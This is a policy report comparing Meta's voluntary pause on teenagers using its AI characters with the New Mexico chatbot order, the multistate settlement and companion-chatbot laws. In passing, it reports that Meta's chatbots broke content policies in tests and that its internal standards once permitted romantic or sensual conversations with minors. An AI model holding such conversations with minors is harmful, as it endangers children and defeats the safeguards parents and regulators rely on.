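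Outsiders have trouble checking a company's claims about its own safeguards. In *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025) told senators that platforms' terms of service created significant legal uncertainty for independent safety testing. When the Cybersafety Research Center did audit dozens of safety tools from Meta and other social media companies, most fell short, according to Yaël Eisenstat, a former Meta employee who works at the center (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*).

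A voluntary promise also carries no penalty for breaking it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, made this point about the August settlement in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). It wrote that much of the settlement merely required Meta to deliver on commitments it had already made, but that there was "value in setting an enforceable floor". Meta had promised an off switch for AI characters and then postponed it, which shows why such a floor might matter.

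Voluntary measures also leave competitors free to do nothing. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, acknowledged this problem when he called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the terms of Meta's settlement. *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as saying "we need an industry-wide solution" because teenagers move between dozens of apps. Julie Scelfo, the founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction, suspected that Meta was trying to protect its market share. Both could be right, since a company that limits its own product has a commercial reason to want its rivals to face the same limits.

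### How well age checks work

The pause protects teenagers who gave Meta a false birthday only if the company's age prediction software identifies them. Meta published no error rate for the software in the January update, and little evidence about its accuracy is available. Ortutay and Grantham-Philips reported that Meta's use of AI to detect false ages "did not always work", but gave no figures.

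Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, was the first witness in the states' federal trial against the company in August 2026. He testified that Meta had "no goals, no metrics" for detecting and checking users it suspected of being under 13. His testimony is evidence that Meta had neglected age checks, but it concerns younger children than those affected by the pause and does not measure the software's accuracy.

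Gioino mentioned reports of children drawing facial hair on themselves to fool software that estimates age from a face. This trick might not work on Meta's age prediction, which uses clues such as birthday messages, but it shows that some children will put effort into getting around age checks.

Judging the software would require two error rates rather than a single accuracy figure, because it can both miss teenagers and wrongly flag adults. If 100 of every 10,000 self-declared adults were really teenagers, and the software caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the adults, it would find 90 teenagers, miss 10 and flag 198 adults. More than two-thirds of the people flagged would be adults, even though both error rates sound low. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever teenagers are a small share of the accounts checked. Meta could catch more teenagers by lowering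 the threshold for flagging an account, but that would also lock out more adults.

In the August settlement, Meta agreed to regular outside audits of its age checks and to specific limits on how often they misclassify minors as adults. Béjar called this part "reasonably good" because Meta should be "measured on effectiveness, not effort". Meta offered no comparable audits or limits when it announced the pause.

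### Objections to binding rules

Voluntary measures can take effect much faster than laws. Meta planned to carry out the pause within weeks of announcing it. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill that would give online platforms a legal duty of care towards minors, passed the Senate 91 to 3 but failed in the House of Representatives, and it stalled again in 2026. Kristin Bride, who has campaigned for social media reform since the death of her son Carson, acknowledged that legislation cannot keep up with technology (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*).

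Huamani and Ortutay also found that AI companies were adding safeguards somewhat faster than social media companies had. Meta bought Instagram in 2012 but did not introduce Teen Accounts until 2024, while OpenAI introduced accounts for teenagers about four years after launching ChatGPT. The reporters suggested that growing scrutiny from regulators and the public may have motivated the AI companies. If so, companies adopt voluntary measures quickly partly because they fear binding ones. Even at that pace, someone who was 13 when ChatGPT launched would have spent most of their teenage years without those protections.

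Laws could keep up with new products better if they did not name particular ones. The Center for Digital Democracy (2026), another advocacy group, proposed basing accountability on what a system does. If a system reached a disproportionate number of minors, the company would have to show that it was not using prohibited practices on them. Such a rule could apply to a new kind of chatbot without a new act of Congress, though courts would probably have to interpret its broad terms.

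Larry Magid, who runs the internet safety non-profit ConnectSafely, objected to treating all teenagers alike. In *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters*, Magid (2025) warned against confusing how severe harms are with how common they are. He wrote that most young people had positive experiences with chatbots, so parents should decide based on their own child and not on news about serious but rare cases. He disclosed that ConnectSafely advises Meta, Character.AI and OpenAI and has received money from them. These ties are a reason for caution but do not refute his argument, which is as much an objection to the pause as to a law.

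Doe told the Senate that her son got past the screen-time limits and parental controls she had set. Torney testified that only 37% of parents knew their children were using AI, and parents cannot supervise something they do not know about. Doe also compared safeguards for AI to seat belts, which the law requires because the rare crash can be fatal, even though most car journeys end safely. Magid's distinction helps a typical parent decide how worried to be, but a rare harm can still justify a rule when millions of teenagers use a product and the precaution is only a small burden. A complete ban is a greater burden than a seat belt because it also takes the product away from teenagers who benefit from it.

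The Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online, objected on privacy and free-expression grounds. Kate Ruane, director of its Free Expression Project, welcomed the settlement's tools for families but told Gioino that the settlement would "subject all users to invasive age assurance" and limit all children's access to content and services "regardless of their individual needs". A company can rarely identify which users are minors without also checking adults.

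Other advocates thought safeguards could reduce the privacy risk. EPIC supports age checks that collect little data and delete it promptly, and it approved of the settlement's requirements for data security and yearly independent audits, though it said the results remained to be seen. Fairplay was more confident, writing that Meta would have to identify minors "without infringing on the privacy of adults". Voluntary measures also carry the privacy risk, since Meta used age prediction for the pause without accepting any enforceable limits on the data involved.

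Ruane's point about access is harder to answer, because better data security does not help a teenager who has lost a useful service. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told Huamani and Ortutay that AI's benefits for teenagers, such as tutoring, were much easier to identify than those of social media. A rule limited to companions would not affect homework help. But Garcia wanted minors kept off chatbots entirely, and Common Sense Media wanted them kept off Meta's assistant, so Ruane's objection is stronger against those demands.

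At the Senate hearing, critics also described the companies' legal defences. Senator Richard Blumenthal said that companies call a chatbot a service, not a product, to avoid the laws that make manufacturers liable for defects. They also invoke the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Blumenthal compared a harmful chatbot to a car with defective brakes. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association argued that the problem was not the content but the programming that keeps children engaged and leads them to believe a chatbot is human. That distinction is hard to apply because a chatbot's words are also how it keeps users engaged.

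The courts have not resolved these questions. Garcia testified that the court in her case had rejected the free-speech defence "so far", and the parties later agreed to settle before a trial. In the states' case, Meta relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. According to EPIC, an appeals court ruled that it could not yet hear Meta's appeal on that issue, and the settlement followed. Congress could amend Section 230 or define chatbots as products, but it could not override the First Amendment with an ordinary law.

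The Trump administration objected on different grounds, saying that regulation, especially by individual states, could slow AI companies' growth and cause the United States to lose its lead over other countries. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked the witnesses whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI, none of them supported the idea. Raine said the technology was too dangerous and had moved too fast. Support for federal rules extended beyond the campaigners. ITIF's *Meta’s Settlement Shows the Costs of Congress’ Failure to Set National Rules* (2026), a statement from a technology policy think tank, criticized leaving Congress's job to the courts.

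### Why the August 2026 settlement did not satisfy campaigners

On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and change its apps for minors. A court could enforce the terms once a judge approved them. Campaigners had wanted enforceable duties, and most welcomed the deal, but they still asked for legislation.

In Fairplay's *States’ Settlement with Meta Shows There’s a Long Way to Go* (2026), Golin called the terms the most significant yet imposed on Meta and said closer monitoring was critical for a company that had "made a mockery of self-regulation". But he thought the settlement relied too much on parental tools and break reminders. It also did not turn off recommendation algorithms by default. He asked Senate leaders to hold a vote on KOSA the following month.

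Scelfo told Gioino that the settlement was "great news to wake up to" but that the money, roughly 1% of Meta's market value, was inadequate. She did not expect other companies to change on their own, because "the only thing that stops them is adequate regulation and enforcement". Hagstrom (2026) reported in *Parent activist says Meta settlement is 'peanuts'* that Cheryl Brown, who lost her daughter to cyberbullying, called the sum "peanuts" and urged Congress to pass KOSA.

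Steyer was more enthusiastic. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement* (2026), he called the product changes excellent and said the deal proved that "the prospect of paying real money works". He still wanted as much as possible written into law, so that the rules would cover other companies and features not yet invented. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Blumenthal pointed out that the terms had to last only ten years, according to MLex's *US Senators Blackburn, Blumenthal say Meta settlement is first step* (2026).

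Others thought the critics expected too much of a settlement. Phillip Yannella, a privacy lawyer, told Gioino that the terms were "steps in the right direction" and that children's advocates would naturally take a maximalist view. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, wrote that settlements require compromise and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied. The groups' dissatisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the states negotiated badly. But the limits they identified are real, since even a good settlement with Meta cannot bind its competitors.

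Most of this criticism concerned social media feeds, but Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, also addressed AI characters. He told Gioino that he had hoped the national settlement would include the "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors" that his state had won in court. Like Fairplay, he asked Congress to go further, and he was drafting state legislation on chatbots before the federal trial began.

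## What courts and legislatures have since required

After Meta closed its AI characters to teenagers, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to keep minors out of romantic and sexual conversations with its chatbots. The order applies only in New Mexico, and Meta has said it will appeal. Nearly all the other states settled with Meta in August 2026 on terms that deal mainly with time limits, notifications and age checks on Facebook and Instagram. California and New York already had laws on companion chatbots when Meta announced the pause, but neither required it to close the characters to teenagers.

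### New Mexico's verdict and public-nuisance ruling

On 24 March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times, and it set the penalty at $375 million. According to the August decision of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, jurors had to count the people under 18 in the state who used Meta's platforms because the company had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. They arrived at 75,000 and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each violation. By comparison, Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024. The verdict penalized Meta for what it had told the public and did not require it to change any product.

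Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the second half of the case alone. On 6 August he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance. His grounds were that Meta's platforms had contributed to a mental health crisis among young people and had facilitated the sexual exploitation of children (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*).

Judge Biedscheid returned to the factory comparison several times. According to IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital Superfund site*, Meta had raised it first, hoping to limit the remedies. The comparison also helped the state, because one factory can be liable for a nuisance even if others pollute too. The judge found that Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and other companies shared responsibility for the harm, so he reduced the amount Meta had to pay instead of dismissing the claim.

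Biedscheid still ordered Meta to pay $567 million. The money goes into a fund for reducing the harm, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment, although PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* described it as a fine. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme, but Biedscheid allowed five years, reasoning that a longer one would treat harms that did not yet exist. The jury's penalty brought the total to $942 million, according to the New Mexico Legislature's briefing for state legislators, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

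In October, New Mexico won a far larger sum in a case unrelated to the chatbot order, over privacy and content moderation on Facebook (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

### The ban on romantic and sexual conversations

The chatbot order takes up three of the decision's 201 numbered paragraphs. Biedscheid told Meta to "prohibit and prevent" New Mexico users under 18 from engaging in "romantic or sexualized interactions with Meta's artificial intelligence chatbots", and adults in the state from using a chatbot in a manner that "simulates or discusses a sexualized or romantic interaction" with anyone under 18.

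He wrote that Meta had spent much of the trial showing how often teenagers got around its age checks and other safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as instructed. He thought it "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that teenagers and others would misuse them. Meta's own trial evidence makes its dismissal of the Wall Street Journal's tests as hypothetical hard to maintain.

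Unlike the pause, the ban also covers the Meta AI assistant and restricts adults. But it allows teenagers to talk to the characters about anything except romance and sex, so Meta could reopen the characters to teenagers in New Mexico without breaking the order, as long as its filters worked.

That condition may be hard to meet. Biedscheid asked only for "reasonable best efforts" on one of the age-prediction tools in the same decision, but he added no such qualification to the chatbot ban. If the ban is read literally, a single romantic exchange with a 15-year-old would violate it. Meta's chatbots had broken its content policies in internal tests, and even a much better filter would sometimes fail. A cautious company might therefore keep teenagers away from the characters altogether as the surest way to comply, although the order does not require this.

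Meta could also dispute the order's wording. The order does not define "romantic", and "discusses" could cover a great deal. A mother in Albuquerque who asked the assistant for advice about her 16-year-old daughter's boyfriend would, on a literal reading, be discussing a romantic interaction with a minor. A sensible judge is unlikely to punish Meta for answering her, but companies often challenge such broad wording when an order restricts speech.

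Elsewhere in the decision, Biedscheid refused to regulate Meta's recommendation algorithms, partly because doing so would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230. He did not explain why a limit on what a chatbot may discuss avoids the same objections, and the First Amendment question remains open. The Section 230 objection may be easier to answer, because that law concerns what users post, while Meta's own software writes the chatbot's replies.

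Biedscheid's orders leave a gap because they all exclude WhatsApp, where Meta's characters had been available since their launch in 2023. He excluded the app because it does not recommend strangers or harmful content to teenagers. That is a good reason to treat WhatsApp differently in a case about predators and feeds, but it has little bearing on chatbots, which can produce a sexual conversation without recommending anyone. Meta, however, applied the pause to all its apps.

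The ban also depends on Meta knowing who is under 18. Biedscheid called age verification the key to making the platforms safe but concluded that the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law on collecting data from children under 13, barred him from ordering the stronger tools the state wanted. He adopted Meta's proposals, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient". If Meta believes a user is under 18 but cannot estimate an exact age, it must treat the user as a minor until they prove otherwise. It must also let people appeal when it gets their age wrong, which Meta had not mentioned when it announced the pause.

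### Who enforces the New Mexico order

Biedscheid refused the state's request for an independent child safety monitor because the proposal was vague and would have let the monitor set the standards as well as measure whether Meta met them. Meta must instead file its own compliance report with the court every 30 June and 31 December. The New Mexico Department of Justice can have any agency or outside body it chooses review those reports. If Meta falls short, the state can ask the court for further relief or penalties, but the decision does not set a penalty amount for a breach. Biedscheid may still appoint a monitor later for any requirement that causes repeated disputes.

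These obligations last five years, during which Meta may not weaken the minimum protections without the state's written agreement or the court's permission. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond to secure the judgment.

Meta said it would appeal the August ruling, and PBS reported that the company had no deadline for introducing the new measures. Meta had also said it would appeal the jury's verdict, according to News From The States. In April, before Biedscheid had decided on remedies, Meta threatened to withdraw its apps from New Mexico, according to Gioino. The state's demands at the time went well beyond chatbots.

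Attorney General Torrez called the judgment a "blueprint" for other states and countries, according to a report carried by KSL NewsRadio. Another state would need its own verdict, settlement or statute, because Biedscheid's authority extends only to accounts in New Mexico. Less than three weeks after his ruling, most of the states that might have followed the blueprint in court settled with Meta.

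### The settlement with most other states

The states' federal trial against Meta opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. It was a test case brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, as Calvert explained. It ended in its second week, when Meta agreed on 26 August to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion. Texas announced a separate agreement worth more than $1 billion, which brings the total to roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. New Mexico, which already had its own judgment, stayed out of the settlement. Florida also stayed out, because its attorney general did not think the terms were tough enough, according to Ortutay, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*.

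The main agreement is a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order and can enforce. It reached the court at 6 a.m., so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had little time to read it. The Daily Journal reported that she worried about ways around the new parental controls and about teenagers whose parents could not or would not supervise their accounts. But she did not want to prolong an immensely complicated case "for a tweak", and she entered the judgment later that day.

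MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) confirmed that the judge had approved the settlement, though several accounts published that day still describe it as awaiting approval. MLex counted 27 state attorneys general in the case before her. The other states need separate consent judgments. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reported that no state would receive its first guaranteed payment until a court had entered a consent judgment for that state.

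Most of the duties concern when and how long teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. By default, users under 18 get two hours a day across both apps and no access to their feeds between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either limit. Meta must also silence most notifications during school hours, hide like counts, offer a feed that does not rely on personal recommendations, and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) also lists a duty to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

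Biedscheid's time limit is looser, allowing teenagers in New Mexico 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, but it is also stricter because it is mandatory and parents cannot lift it.

According to Meta (2026), most of the settlement's terms last ten years, but the daily limit and the night block initially last five. Both would extend to ten years and become stricter if TikTok and YouTube accepted similar terms. About $5.3 billion of the money also depends on those two companies introducing comparable limits and making payments of their own. Gonzalez Rogers questioned how likely that was, since neither company was a party to the case. Lawyers for the states and Meta replied that some states were already suing the two companies or considering legislation with similar requirements.

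Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* quoted Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann, who thought Meta might succeed in pushing the whole industry towards strict age checks. He did not think the settlement would stop the many other lawsuits over addictive features. Individuals and school districts can still pursue their own claims, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

The settlement provides the independent scrutiny that New Mexico requested but did not get. Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices must agree on an outside auditor, who will have access to the company's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. The auditor will test Meta's compliance every year for five years, report to the committee and publish summaries. Most of Meta's duties last ten years, so the later years have no scheduled audits. The states can ask the courts to enforce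 the terms throughout, but parents cannot sue Meta for breaking them.

### Whether the settlement covers chatbots

Published descriptions of the national settlement support Torrez's statement that it lacks New Mexico's chatbot ban. Meta, the California Attorney General's Office and JURIST each listed the main duties it imposes, and none of the lists includes a chatbot rule. A summary can omit a minor clause, but California's attorney general had good reason to publicize a chatbot ban if he had won one.

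The omission is probably due to the lawsuit's age. The states sued in 2023, the year Meta launched its AI characters, and accused the company of encouraging compulsive use, misleading the public and collecting young children's data. The Wall Street Journal and Reuters published their findings about the chatbots two years later.

A few of the general terms could still affect AI characters. Better age checks would help Meta apply any restriction on the characters. The California Attorney General's Office also described an injunction against false or misleading statements about safety features, which could apply if Meta reopened the characters to teenagers and exaggerated what its parental controls can do.

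The time limits might do less than parents expect. Meta excluded direct messages from the daily limit and the night block so that teenagers could stay in touch with friends and family. People talk to AI characters in the same inboxes, and Meta's summary is unclear on whether those conversations count as direct messages. If they do and Meta ends the pause, a teenager could talk to a character at 2 a.m., when the feed is blocked.

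None of the published terms would prevent Meta from ending the pause, so Torrez's comparison is fair. However, he was comparing the settlement with his own victory, and he picked a point on which New Mexico had done better, while the other states did better on outside auditing.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Biedscheid wrote that several of the problems before him needed action by a legislature. He could bind only one company, and strict rules for Meta alone might send teenagers to its rivals. He noted that the limits on social media in Britain, the European Union and Australia had come from parliaments rather than from judges in individual cases.

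California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, had been in force for about three weeks when Meta announced the pause. It applies to AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Meta's AI characters fit this description closely. Whether the law covers Meta's AI assistant is less certain, although the exemption for bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity seems too narrow to exclude it.

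Under SB 243, a company must have a procedure for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer at-risk users to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that the chatbot is artificial and, at least every three hours, remind them of this and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or directly telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

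These duties are much narrower than New Mexico's ban. A chatbot could tell a 14-year-old that it loved her without breaking SB 243, so most of the "romantic or sensual" conversation that Meta's internal standards once permitted would remain legal. The word "knows" also weakens the law, because a teenager who gave a false birthday might fall outside the rules for minors. Courts would have to decide whether an estimate by age prediction software counts as knowledge. But unlike the settlement, SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

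Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit conversation. He feared the bill could lead to a total ban on minors' use of such products. Three months later, Meta voluntarily banned minors from using its own AI characters, though it described the ban as temporary.

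New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and protects adults as well as minors. It covers companions that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue, which would include any of Meta's characters that behaved this way. Companies must detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, and must remind users at the start of a conversation and every three hours that they are not talking to a person. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. The law has no separate ban on romantic conversations with minors.

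In Congress, the GUARD Act would go furthest. Besides banning AI companions for minors, the bill as introduced would require companies to check every user's age and create criminal fines of up to $100,000 for chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors. Its definition of AI companions would cover Meta's characters, so it would in effect make the pause permanent in the United States. The bill has cleared a Senate committee, but both chambers still have to pass it.

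The Kids Online Safety Act targets online platforms more than companion chatbots. Gioino reported that it and the App Store Accountability Act advanced from committee in March 2026 and then stalled. Meta supports requiring app stores to verify ages and obtain parents' approval for downloads, which would shift some responsibility to Apple and Google. Such a law would give Meta better information about which users are teenagers, but it would not restrict AI characters. Biedscheid had mentioned the same solution but concluded that he had no power to order it because the app stores were not before his court.

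Torrez wants to write chatbot protections into New Mexico law. *New Mexico’s attorney general reportedly pushes new social media safety laws* (Gioino, 2026) reported his wider campaign for legislation on 17 August, the day before the Oakland trial opened. A statute could apply to Character.AI and OpenAI as well as Meta, and it wouldn't have to expire after five years. It could also survive if Meta overturned Biedscheid's order on grounds specific to the nuisance claim, although a First Amendment ruling might threaten both the statute and the order.

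Abroad, Australia has the most relevant rules. Since December 2025, large social media platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. This cuts younger teenagers off from AI characters on Instagram and Facebook, but the rule does not cover Messenger or WhatsApp. Separate industry codes, in force since March 2026, cover chatbots directly and require companies to protect minors from sexually explicit and self-harm material. The codes would apply to Meta's characters if the characters could produce such material. The maximum penalty under either set of rules is A$49.5 million. Britain and France also moved towards social media bans for under-16s in 2026, according to Gioino.

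### The pause and the binding rules compared

The pause is still the most restrictive measure in one respect, because it keeps teenagers everywhere from using the characters at all, but it is also the easiest to undo.

Although the pause is voluntary, a state could sue Meta for deception if the company claimed to have closed the characters to teenagers but knowingly left them open, since the New Mexico jury penalised it for misleading people about its platforms. Deception law would not help a parent who objected to Meta openly ending the pause.

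| Measure | What it forbids | Who can lift it | Who checks compliance | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's pause | Any use of AI characters by teenagers, worldwide | Meta | Meta | No set penalty; a false claim about the pause could lead to a lawsuit |
| New Mexico order | Romantic or sexualized chatbot conversations with minors, and adults' simulation or discussion of such interactions with minors | The court, or Meta with the state's written agreement; expires after five years, not counting appeals if Meta posts a bond | Meta reports twice a year; the state reviews | Penalties or further orders at the court's discretion |
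| Multistate settlement | By default, more than two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, or use of the feeds from midnight to 6 a.m.; no published chatbot ban | A parent, for these two limits; the courts can modify the terms | An independent auditor, yearly for five years | Court enforcement at the states' request; no private lawsuits over breaches |
| California's SB 243 | Running a companion chatbot without a suicide-prevention procedure; failing to take reasonable measures against certain sexual content for known minors | The California legislature | Companies report to a state office from July 2027; injured users can sue | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |
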